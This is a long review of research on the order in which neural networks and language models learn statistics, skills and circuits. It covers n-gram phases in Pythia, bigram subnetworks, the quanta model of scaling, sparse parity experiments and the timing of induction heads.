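In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks use the low-order statistics of their inputs first and the higher-order ones later. They called this the distributional simplicity bias. Their simplest example was a single neuron trained to separate two classes of points. At first its weights pointed along the line between the two class averages. The weights then turned to account for the covariances, relying less on directions in which the points of one class vary a lot. Finally, higher-order statistics moved the weights towards the solution that makes no errors.

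The calculation does not extend to deep networks, so for those Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation reproduced only the means and covariances of each class. Image generators produced two better ones. The researchers trained one network on the real photographs and others, from the same starting weights, on the imitations, then tested them all on real photographs. The network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. Those trained on the better imitations matched the network trained on real photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So for about the first 50 steps, the network trained on real photographs gained no accuracy from anything beyond means and covariances.

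The same order appeared in a network pretrained on a different image collection, so its starting weights were large and strongly correlated. The saddle-to-saddle theory predicts stages mainly for small starting weights. The order in which a network learns statistics may therefore have a different cause from the order in which units join it.

### Test data with only the simple statistics left

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real data and altering the test data. They reasoned that if a network uses only low-order statistics, giving an image the low-order statistics of another class should change the network's answer, and removing all higher-order structure should not reduce its accuracy.

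The first test used images from one class, edited so that their means and covariances matched those of another class while the pixels changed as little as possible. An edited aeroplane still looks much like an aeroplane, yet after about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The second test used generated images that were as random as possible given the right low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked early on images with only the right first-order statistics, and later and higher on images that also had the right covariances. Both accuracies then fell, often below chance. Network size made little difference.

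To extend the method to text, Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of quantity as means and covariances. One can encode a text as a list of variables, such as "the first word is *the*" and "the second word is *cat*", each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. The product of those two is 1 only when the text starts with "the cat", so its average over many texts is the frequency of that pair.

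They then generated text from the unigram and bigram frequencies of Pythia's training data and measured Pythia models' loss on it. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256 of 143,000, then rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text.

The best predictor for bigram text is a table of bigram frequencies, since nothing else in the text carries information. If a model's loss on this text rises, the model has therefore moved away from predicting by such a table. "This model predicts the next word from the current one" might be a good explanation of the checkpoint at step 256, but it would no longer describe the model's behaviour at step 1,000. We can't tell from the rise whether the bigram mechanism has gone or still operates while other mechanisms change its output. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features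 eclipse the early ones, and that larger models have the capacity to retain more of what they learned first.

After step 1,000, the loss on the artificial text fell again, most clearly in larger models, but the models had not returned to their early approximation. At late checkpoints, the 12-billion-weight model's loss decreased from the beginning of each artificial text to its end. The model was apparently inferring each text's statistics from the earlier part of that text, which it had not done at the early low point in loss.

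Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that a model that fills in missing words learns statistics in a similar sequence. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and tested it on imitations that kept only the interactions between words up to a fixed order. Its loss on the low-order imitations levelled off after about 60 passes through the data, while its loss on the high-order ones kept falling. The low-order loss did not rise again, so a later rise in low-order loss is a less general finding than the learning sequence.

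### The same phases in 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the broadest measurement for language models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They collected 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, including the Pythia suite. The others used Mamba or RWKV, which process text through a running summary instead of attention. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to each of over 110,000 words, given the words before it. The words came from natural sentences that did not occur in the training data.

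They compared these probabilities with the words' n-gram probabilities for *n* from 1 to 5. In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then that with bigrams, and so on to longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

A second analysis predicted each model's probabilities from three simple heuristics: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to the words before it. The heuristics fit best early in training, when frequency had its strongest influence, and at their best they explained 86% to 98% of the variance between words, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, most in the largest models, but the heuristics still explained at least half of the variance at the end of training. Even late in training, the models gave common words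 more probability than the 5-gram statistics warranted.

Michaelov and colleagues trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on identical data, and from step 80 onwards the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. The small Mamba and RWKV models saw only about 2 billion words or word fragments, so their later development is unknown.

This helps with predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one, but it weakens the inference from behaviour to circuits. A Mamba model has no attention heads, so its mechanism for moving from bigrams to trigrams cannot have the same components as a transformer's. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may determine the phases. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns tend to be low-order.

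### Whether simple statistics need only small circuits

We have a theoretical reason to expect the first step, from unigrams to bigrams, to go from a small mechanism to a larger one. Either model can be written as a table of next-word probabilities, with a row for every current word and a column for every possible next word. In a unigram model all the rows are the same, so one component in the sense of Saxe and colleagues can represent the whole table. A bigram model has a different row for each word and needs many components.

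Rende and colleagues built a case in which a network's size sets an exact limit on how many words can interact. They used simplified attention layers that square their output before passing it on. A stack of *n* such layers can represent interactions between at most 2^(*n* − 1) + 1 words, so one layer handles pairs, two handle triples and three handle groups of up to five. They then trained a three-layer network on artificial sequences in which the symbols interacted in fours. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best model of pairs, then at that of the best model of triples. The layers also came into use one after another, beginning with the last.

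In other networks, learning more complex statistics does not require a larger circuit. The single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied used means first, then covariances, then higher-order statistics, but the boundary it drew between the classes was a straight line throughout. Induction heads are an example in text. Two attention heads can continue a repeated sequence, even though this depends on words that may be hundreds of positions apart, which no short n-gram captures.

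Researchers therefore have to measure a circuit's size directly, and the circuit for unigrams is very small. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) describes how to build the unigram stage into a network before training by setting one constant per word in the final layer to the logarithm of that word's frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds something similar in trained BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, where part of the preference for common words comes from a single set of constants near the output.

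In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that one direction in the output matrix, which turns a model's final internal state into a score for every token, encodes the word frequencies of the training data. They found it in models from 0.4 billion to 405 billion weights. This small mechanism, the first in the sequence, is absent at the start of training but forms early. In Pythia models of several sizes, the error in the frequencies it encodes fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps. Finished models rely on the direction heavily when the context is uninformative and less as the context becomes clearer. Weakening it improved a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, while equal changes along random directions made them worse.

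### Bigram subnetworks

The direct evidence for bigrams comes from *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025). Chang and Bergen searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that would predict like a bigram table when every other weight was zero. They attached an adjustable switch to each weight, then trained the switches so that the model's predictions matched the bigram probabilities, with a penalty for every weight that stayed on. They always kept the embeddings, which convert tokens into internal vectors and back.

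The match to bigram predictions stopped improving at about 10 million active weights, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well:

| Model | Weights in the subnetwork | Share of weights outside the embeddings | Subnetwork's correlation with bigrams | Full model's correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
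| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The first layer of neurons contained more of these weights than any other layer. Removing the bigram subnetwork ruined the models. GPT-2 large, for example, continued a prompt with nothing but line breaks, though its text remained fluent when Chang and Bergen instead removed an equally large random set of weights from the same layers. For Pythia 1B, they also selected a subnetwork that preserved the full model's predictions, and it shared about 15 times more weights with the bigram subnetwork than expected by chance.

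These results fit the picture of a small early mechanism on which later ones depend, but the small weight counts exclude the embeddings, which in Pythia 1B hold roughly 200 million weights. Chang and Bergen also found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986 in a version of Pythia 1B whose weights were all random except for trained embeddings. This search put no penalty on size, but its success means that much of the bigram information is in the embeddings, and that a good match is weak evidence that training built a dedicated circuit. The removal experiments are stronger evidence, but they show only that the weights matter to the model, not that bigram prediction is all they do. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the subnetwork is unique, or that the full model makes a bigram prediction internally before refining it.

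They also counted individual weights, but the claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones is about units such as neurons and heads. A million weights could belong to a few hundred neurons or be spread across many thousands.

### Behaviour and mechanism on different dates

The order in which behaviours appear can show the order in which circuits form only if each behaviour appears at about the same time as its circuit. This was not the case for bigrams in Pythia 1B, where the subnetwork matched bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model did. The bigram mechanism was still improving while the model's behaviour was shifting to longer contexts. The mechanism later became less compact. The best 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training, perhaps because other computations had taken over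 some of the same weights.

A mechanism can also form before the behaviour it supports. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) follows a small language model that learned bigrams in its first 900 steps and common three- and four-word sequences by step 6,500. During that second period, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read each other's output, before any sign of this appeared in the model's predictions or attention patterns.

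Part of such a delay can come from the output matrix, which also has to be learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost without error whether the subject was singular or plural from the internal state of the 6.9-billion-weight model, but the model's own answers were still no better than chance. The paper also found that, in much smaller models, raising only the output matrix's learning rate let the models express sooner what they had encoded, with little effect on their final loss. The training step at which a behaviour appears can therefore change even when the rest of the training recipe stays the same. The gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs is largest in the first 1% or so of training, which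 is also when Pythia models pass from unigrams to bigrams and beyond.

The order in which these behaviours appear therefore supports a claim about circuit size only for the first step, from word frequencies to bigrams. The mechanism for frequencies is a single direction, while the one for bigrams takes around a million weights in addition to the embeddings. For longer n-grams, the evidence about size is indirect. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies neurons that respond to particular n-grams and finds more of them in larger models, with a wider gap for longer n-grams. Longer n-grams may well take up more neurons, but there are also far more of them to store, so the extra neurons could form many small mechanisms as easily as a few large ones. Chang and Bergen's search could help distinguish these possibilities if someone ran it for trigrams and 4-grams, included the embeddings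 in the count, and compared how many neurons and heads each subnetwork used at the same accuracy.

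## Frequency, difficulty and prerequisites as rival explanations of the order

A short phrase is at least as common as any longer phrase that contains it. For example, "one of the" cannot occur more often than "of the", which cannot occur more often than "the". Language models that learn word frequencies first, then bigrams, then longer n-grams therefore also generally learn common patterns before rarer ones. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may just learn frequent patterns first. They apply this idea to other kinds of simplicity too, such as networks' tendency to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly oscillating ones. On this account, networks would learn simple patterns first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common.

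The explanations based on frequency and circuit size predict different learning orders when a common pattern needs a large circuit and a rare pattern needs a small one. Natural text contains few clear cases of either, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks in which researchers set the frequency of each pattern.

### An order set by frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what would happen if frequency alone decided the order. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities appear suddenly. They proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or has not learned. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm. A well-trained network should first learn the quanta that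 reduce the loss most.

The derivation assumes that each prediction relies on a single quantum and that learning any quantum improves the predictions that rely on it by the same amount. The most useful quantum is then the most common one. The derivation also assumes that *p*ₖ, the share of predictions that need the *k*-th most common quantum, is proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), where α is positive. Word frequencies follow a similar law.

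After the network has learned the first *n* quanta, its avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it has not learned. Summing *k*^−(α + 1) over all *k* above *n* gives approximately *n*^−α / α, so the avoidable loss falls as *n*^−α. If α is 0.4, a network that has learned ten times as many quanta has about 40% as much avoidable loss.

The gradient is an average over examples, so a quantum needed by half as many examples receives half as much gradient. Michaud and colleagues therefore suppose that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. If the first takes *T* steps, the *n*-th takes *T* × *n*^(α + 1). If α is 0.4, the tenth quantum takes 25 times as long as the first and the hundredth takes 631 times as long. After *S* steps, the network has learned approximately (*S*/*T*)^(1/(α + 1)) quanta, and its avoidable loss has fallen as *S*^(−α/(α + 1)).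 With the same α, ten times as many steps would cut that loss roughly in half.

In the quanta model, circuit size does not affect this order, because every quantum is assumed to take up the same number of weights. A small network would still learn the quanta at the top of the list, and a larger one would learn those and then more from further down. If the quanta model is right, interpretability researchers could extrapolate from small models to large ones even though training does not build small circuits first.

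Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a task called multitask sparse parity. It has 500 subtasks, and in each the network must compute the parity of a different hidden set of three bits among the same 100. Another 500 bits indicate which subtask applies. The subtasks are equally hard, but their frequencies follow the power law above with α at 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly. The network learned the most common subtask within about 1,000 steps and some of the rare ones only after about 100,000.

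The networks learned subtasks roughly in order of frequency, but a subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, where the theory predicted ten. Results were also noisier across networks of different widths than across training sets of different sizes, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. A small network might therefore not learn exactly the most frequent subtasks.

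Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a much larger departure from the predicted times. They trained a network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve quickly on it just as it finished learning the common one. They named this the Domino effect.

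They reproduced it in a simplified model trained with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. When two tasks depend on the same weights, the common task has the larger gradient and determines nearly every sign. The rare task hardly improves until the common one has almost no error left. The network then learns the rare task at full speed, so learning both takes about twice as long as learning one alone, however rare the second is. Under SGD, the delay grew in proportion to the rarity of the second task, and Adam's results fell between those of SGD and sign descent.

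In these experiments, the order in which tasks were learned therefore depended on their frequency, and the optimiser only changed the gaps between them. Muon also discards the size of the gradient, but for whole components of a weight matrix instead of single weights. Two tasks that use separate components do not compete over the signs of the updates, so they can be learned at the same time. Equalising the steps can make the order clearer or remove it, depending on whether the optimiser equalises them across single weights or whole components.

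### Looking for quanta in Pythia

The evidence from language models is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights outside the embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if the model had learned a single missing quantum, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

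"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes tokens whose loss falls gradually with model size as "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. On this reading, several quanta help to predict the token, and models of different sizes have learned different numbers of them. But the paper acknowledges that the improvement could be truly gradual, or that larger models could learn something different instead of adding to the quanta that smaller models have learned. Even the sharp drops in loss on other tokens could be noise, because the paper used only one training run at each model size.

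They also tried to measure how often a model uses each quantum. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the assumption that similar gradients mean similar mechanisms. Many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the scaling of the models' loss. The difference is within the method's estimated error of at least 0.2, but on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. With errors this large, the two exponents for the language models could easily agree by chance.

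The 2023 paper says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Michaud raised further doubts in a January 2026 essay: what a network learns can depend on its random seed, nobody has formally defined the mechanisms that are supposed to be discrete, and no clean experiment would prove the hypothesis false. The Pythia results illustrate the last problem. A sudden improvement counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement counts as many, so almost any curve fits the hypothesis unless researchers can identify the quanta independently.

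### Small circuits that are hard to find

In multitask sparse parity, every hidden set had three bits. Enlarging the set increases the task's difficulty much faster than the circuit's size. Going from three bits to six raises the minimum number of hidden neurons a two-layer ReLU network needs to compute the parity from three to six, but it raises the number of possible sets among 100 bits from 161,700 to about 1.19 billion.

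Since a near miss does no better than guessing, one might expect gradient descent to wander about until it happened upon the right set.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on sparse parity, with strings of up to 30 bits and hidden sets of up to four. The number of training steps grew roughly as the string length raised to a power proportional to the number of hidden bits. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly, as it would if a blind search had suddenly succeeded, but they showed that training was not searching blindly.

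Several findings rule out a blind search. In a million runs, no network succeeded almost immediately, whereas a blind search would sometimes succeed that early by luck. Runs that began from the same weights took similar time even when they used different training examples. Making the network wider soon stopped speeding up learning, although more neurons would let a blind search try more sets in parallel.

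The gradient contains a faint signal from the start of training. Barak and colleagues calculated the gradient for a single ReLU neuron whose incoming weights all start at one. Averaged over all possible inputs, it is slightly stronger for bits in the hidden set than for the others. With *D* bits in total and *k* in the hidden set, the difference shrinks as *D* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2. The noise in an average over *m* examples shrinks as 1/√*m*, so the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows as *D* to the power *k* − 1, as in the analysis by Singh and colleagues. With 100 bits in total, ignoring constants and logarithms, detecting it takes 10,000 examples for three hidden bits and 10 billion for six.

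During the plateau, training slowly amplifies this signal. In one experiment, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss barely moved. Barak and colleagues proved that when an idealised network that multiplies several sums together is trained on long strings, almost all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%.

A sudden drop in the loss therefore marks when a circuit becomes good enough to help, which can be long after it began to form. Two circuits can grow at the same time for most of a training run, and the order of the drops in loss shows only which finished first.

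### Circuits that depend on other circuits

Some circuits are hard to find directly but much easier to assemble from others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta model omits this because it usually treats skills as independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on strings of 64 bits with four basic subtasks and one composite subtask. Each basic subtask was to compute the parity of its own hidden set of four bits, and the composite subtask was to compute the parity of all 16 hidden bits. The five subtasks were equally common, so frequency could not determine the order in which they were learned.

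The networks learned the basic subtasks first. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 then learned the composite subtask within 2 billion training examples, usually within 200 million. None of 40 networks trained only on the composite subtask learned it within the same limit, even though every example was a composite one.

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. A network that already computes the four basic parities can avoid that search, because it only has to find the parity of four results. Depth helped, as expected if the first layer computes the basic parities and the second combines them. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned much more slowly.

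However, networks with one hidden layer also did better when the data included the basic subtasks, even though they cannot combine the parities in this way. Part of the benefit must have another cause, which the experiment does not identify. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and do not claim that real skills depend on one another so strongly.

Prerequisites produce an order from small to large if the size of a circuit includes everything it depends on, because the whole cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If size includes only the units that the network adds at each stage, the size order can disappear. For example, the final parity in this experiment combines four values, just like the basic parities that came before it. Prerequisites also imply no order between two circuits when neither depends on the other.

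### Frequency against difficulty

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency, difficulty and prerequisites in one formula. The time to learn a new computation is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that need the computation and κ is its conditional complexity, or how hard it is to learn given what the network can already compute.

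The formula follows from how gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that would build the new computation. Let *s* be the average slope of the loss in that direction, measured on the examples that need the computation. If the other examples don't affect movement in that direction, each step covers a distance proportional to *p* × *s*. Covering a total distance *d* then takes a number of steps proportional to *d*/(*ps*), so κ is *d*/*s*. Learning a prerequisite lowers κ. For example, a network that can already square a number can compute an eighth power by squaring three times.

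Minniti and colleagues first tested the effect of frequency using 64 two-bit parity tasks of equal difficulty. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network always learned more common tasks earlier.

They then tested frequency against prerequisites by varying only how often a "child" task occurred relative to its "parent" task. The child's answer combined the parent's answer with one new parity. Networks learned the child before the parent in none of 96 cases when the child was 1.1 times as common, in 7 when it was twice as common, and in 73 when it was five times as common. At the highest ratio, the networks mostly seemed to learn the child directly instead of building on the parent.

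The networks had the same functions to learn throughout, yet they appeared to organise them differently when the functions' frequencies changed. A small model and a large one trained on different mixtures of data might therefore perform the same task by different steps, in which case an explanation of one would not carry over to the other.

How a task combines its parts also matters. Minniti and colleagues used NAND, which gives 1 if either input is 0, and 0 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the two parts can therefore determine the answer half the time, and in one of the tasks the loss paused at almost exactly half a bit before falling to zero. Parity has no such halfway point, because one part alone gives no information about the answer.

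The formula is hard to test because κ is hard to know in advance. It depends on the path training takes and on the gradients along the way. If researchers inferred κ from how long a task took to learn, the formula would fit any result. They can test it only where they can hold κ fixed, as with parities of equal size, or calculate it separately.

For tasks that a network can learn gradually, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) predicts the order of learning from a quantity that one can calculate before training. The paper studies mixtures of linear tasks, each made up of independent features of different strengths. The quantity is a feature's utility, which is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. The paper proves that the best possible network with *N* hidden neurons represents the *N* features with the highest utility.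 This theorem is about finished networks, but Huang and colleagues expect training to pick up the features in order of utility, highest first, as it moves from one saddle point to the next.

Suppose one task makes up 60% of the data and spreads its signal evenly over ten features, each with a strength of 0.1, so each feature has a utility of 0.06. Another task makes up 20% of the data and has a single feature of strength 1, so its utility is 0.2. The network learns the second task first, even though it appears a third as often. Unlike the quanta model, this theory gives a reason to expect small circuits before large ones, because if two tasks are equally valuable overall, the one that needs more parts gains less from each part.

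### Useful parts and efficient circuits

The low-hanging fruit prior extends this reasoning to circuits in general. If training is a greedy search, the order depends mainly on the size of the smallest piece that lowers the loss by itself. An algorithm made of two separately useful pieces, each with 10 yes-or-no choices, takes at most about 2,000 attempts to find. An algorithm with 15 choices that helps only when all of them are right could take about 33,000, so the search would probably find the larger, 20-choice algorithm first.

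Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent learns sparse parity by amplifying a signal instead of guessing, which undermines the mechanism in this argument. Their results still mostly support its conclusion, because the number of steps rises steeply with the number of bits that have to be right together.

Another approach, which draws on singular learning theory, ranks circuits by efficiency. A circuit's efficiency is its total reduction of the loss over the training data, divided by its complexity. A larger circuit can therefore rank ahead of a smaller one if it reduces the loss enough.

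For example, a training set might contain 1,000 strings of 50 bits, each labelled with the parity of the same three hidden bits. Memorising one label takes about one bit and reduces the total loss by one bit, for an efficiency of 1. The parity rule is more complex, taking about 14 bits to specify, but it reduces the loss by 1,000 bits, for an efficiency of about 70.

This ranking is a statistical claim about which circuits justify their complexity, given the data. It also implies that the least efficient circuits should stop working first when researchers gradually add noise to a trained network. But, like the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, it does not predict how long training takes to find a circuit. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on small, fixed sets of parity examples, some networks fitted the training examples long before they could label new ones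 correctly. The inefficient circuits came first, probably because the network could memorise each label separately, while a circuit for the parity rule was useless until nearly complete.

### The best predictor in each setting

| Setting | Best predictor of the order |
|---|---|
| Independent parities with hidden sets of the same size | Frequency |
| Equally common parities with hidden sets of different sizes | Difficulty of finding the hidden set |
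| A composite task about as common as its components | Prerequisites |
| A composite task five times as common as its component | Frequency, in most cases |
| Linear tasks with different numbers of features | Frequency multiplied by the strength of each feature |
| A rule and a small, fixed set of examples to memorise | How easily the network can learn each piece separately |

Circuit size is not the best predictor of the order in any of these settings, but it influences several of the quantities that predict it better. In parity tasks, the number of hidden bits sets the exponent with which difficulty grows. In linear tasks, the number of features determines how many ways the signal is divided. Both effects favour small circuits when the tasks are equally common.

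The effect of size on learning time varies greatly between tasks. The gradient calculation for a single neuron implies that a six-bit parity among 100 bits needs about a million times as many examples as a three-bit one. If learning time is also inversely proportional to frequency, the six-bit task would have to be about a million times more common to be learned at the same time. A linear task with ten equal features would have to be only ten times more common than a task with one. The small-to-large order should therefore be most reliable for circuits that are useless until complete, and frequency should reverse it most easily when each part of a circuit helps by itself.

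Language presumably contains skills of both kinds. Huang and colleagues trained open language models from the OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks of known frequency and complexity. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, so both variables matter in real pretraining. For most natural skills, researchers know neither how often the training data require them nor how many separately useful parts they have, so they cannot yet calculate in advance the order in which a model will learn them.

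## The order in which skills and circuits appear in language models

Researchers can observe the order in which a language model learns natural skills by testing its checkpoints. In April 2026, Emmy Liu and colleagues published a large test of this kind, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* They proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that different models learn skills in much the same order, and that they learn combined skills after the component skills. The curriculum is implicit because nobody sorts the training data from easy to hard.

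### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

The test has 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a random string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital, translating a word or working out who "she" refers to. The other 38 chain simple tasks. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires changing the word's form and capitalizing it.

Emmy Liu and colleagues tested ten open models on these tasks. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training, or from the whole run for the Pythia models, which were trained on only 300 billion. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

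The models learned to copy first. Capitalizing letters, finding facts in a short passage and resolving simple pronouns also came early, followed by changing word forms and then translating. Multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last, and the models never learned some tasks.

Emmy Liu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each two models' emergence times, where 1 would mean an identical order. It averaged .81 over all 45 pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93. Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size, reached .87 even though Crystal's training data contained far more code. The orders were least similar, though still clearly related, for the smallest model, Pythia 410M, and the largest, the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2, which is the pair that required the longest extrapolation.

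### Exceptions and thresholds

The prediction about combined skills held less consistently. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components, with ties counted as support for the hypothesis. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both.

All three of the full reversals involve giving a first letter, and the design of the tests may explain them. The simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree". The composite versions ask for the first letter of a single word or of its translation. A model can sometimes get the translation version right without knowing the translation, since "hello" and "hola" both start with *h*. A task designed with two steps can therefore be easier than a task with one. Emmy Liu and colleagues stress that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks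 and might not match how a model solves them.

The agreement between models depends on using a fixed threshold. The mean correlation was .86 with a fixed threshold of 50% instead of 80%. It fell to .53 when Emmy Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching half of a model's own best score on the task, and to .50 when they used 80% of the best score. For Pythia 1.4B and the largest OLMo-2, switching from a fixed 50% to half of the best score reduced the correlation from .72 to .09.

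Emmy Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to distrust relative thresholds, but fixed ones mix up how early a model learns a task with how well it eventually does it. Suppose a model's accuracy rises at a steady rate throughout training, from zero to 100% on copying and from zero to 60% on translation. The model passes 50% on copying halfway through training and on translation five-sixths of the way through, even though it reaches half of its best score on both tasks at the same time.

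The ranking also tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so two models that failed at the same tasks would look similar in their timing. The correlation of .81 is therefore good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, but weaker evidence that the models learn tasks at similar times.

Chance adds some noise because several of the tests are short. Each of the basic logic tasks has 12 two-choice questions. A model guessing at random would get at least 10 right, enough to pass, about 2% of the time, so over 20 checkpoints it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. This noise probably has little effect on the overall result, since the mean correlation was still .79 when Emmy Liu and colleagues required models to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

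A more serious limit is the distance between checkpoints. The paper describes them as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. Even 20 billion is too far apart to show the order of the earliest skills. Pythia models pass through the unigram and bigram phases within about 2 billion tokens, so whatever a model learned in that period would already be present at the first checkpoint after the start. The checkpoints can show the order of skills that emerge over hundreds of billions of tokens, but not whether the first mechanisms are the smallest.

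*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) finds a consistent order in how models learn three kinds of grammatical knowledge during this earlier period. Before step 100, the models learned which verbs take an object. They learned finer classes of verb next, and relative clauses, which link words that may be far apart, after step 1,000. The paper warns that this order could reflect how often each construction occurs in the training data. The same objection applies to the Implicit Curriculum study. Its models learned from different mixtures of text, but repeated strings are probably far more common than three-step sums in any large English collection.

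For nine of the models, Emmy Liu and colleagues also represented each task by the average internal state just before the model began a correct answer. They then used tasks with similar states to predict how a composite task's accuracy would change over training, without testing any checkpoint on that task. On average, these predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the typical error grew by about 13 percentage points. Much of the success may therefore have come from pairs of closely related tasks, such as "translate from French, then capitalise" and "translate from French, then use small letters". Tasks with similar states might share a circuit, but an average state does not show which heads and neurons produced it.

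### When induction heads form

Researchers can also find out when a circuit forms by looking for its components at each checkpoint. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, did this for induction heads as part of a study of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curves showed a small bump. The improvement was about the same in models of many sizes. The timing is less precise for the large models because they had only 15 checkpoints each.

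The induction circuit spans two layers, so a normal one-layer model cannot build it. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could use information about the preceding token directly, which supplied half of the circuit in advance. One-layer models then also improved at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner than they had without the change. This is unusually good evidence that prerequisites affect timing in language models.

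Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in three newer models that each use about a billion weights per token: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE, which has about 7 billion weights in total. Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens in which a pair appeared once and its first token then appeared again. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the second token of the pair at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position.

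Pythia had at least three induction heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion. These figures are upper limits, because the Pythia checkpoints that Xu tested jump from 1.1 billion tokens to 6.3 billion, and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion. Both models could therefore have formed these heads within the window that Olsson and colleagues found. OLMo already had two of its eventual three induction heads at 10 billion tokens. In all three models, the number of induction heads then stayed roughly constant to the end of training, although some of the heads themselves changed. Xu had only one training run of each model, so the exact timing might differ in another run.

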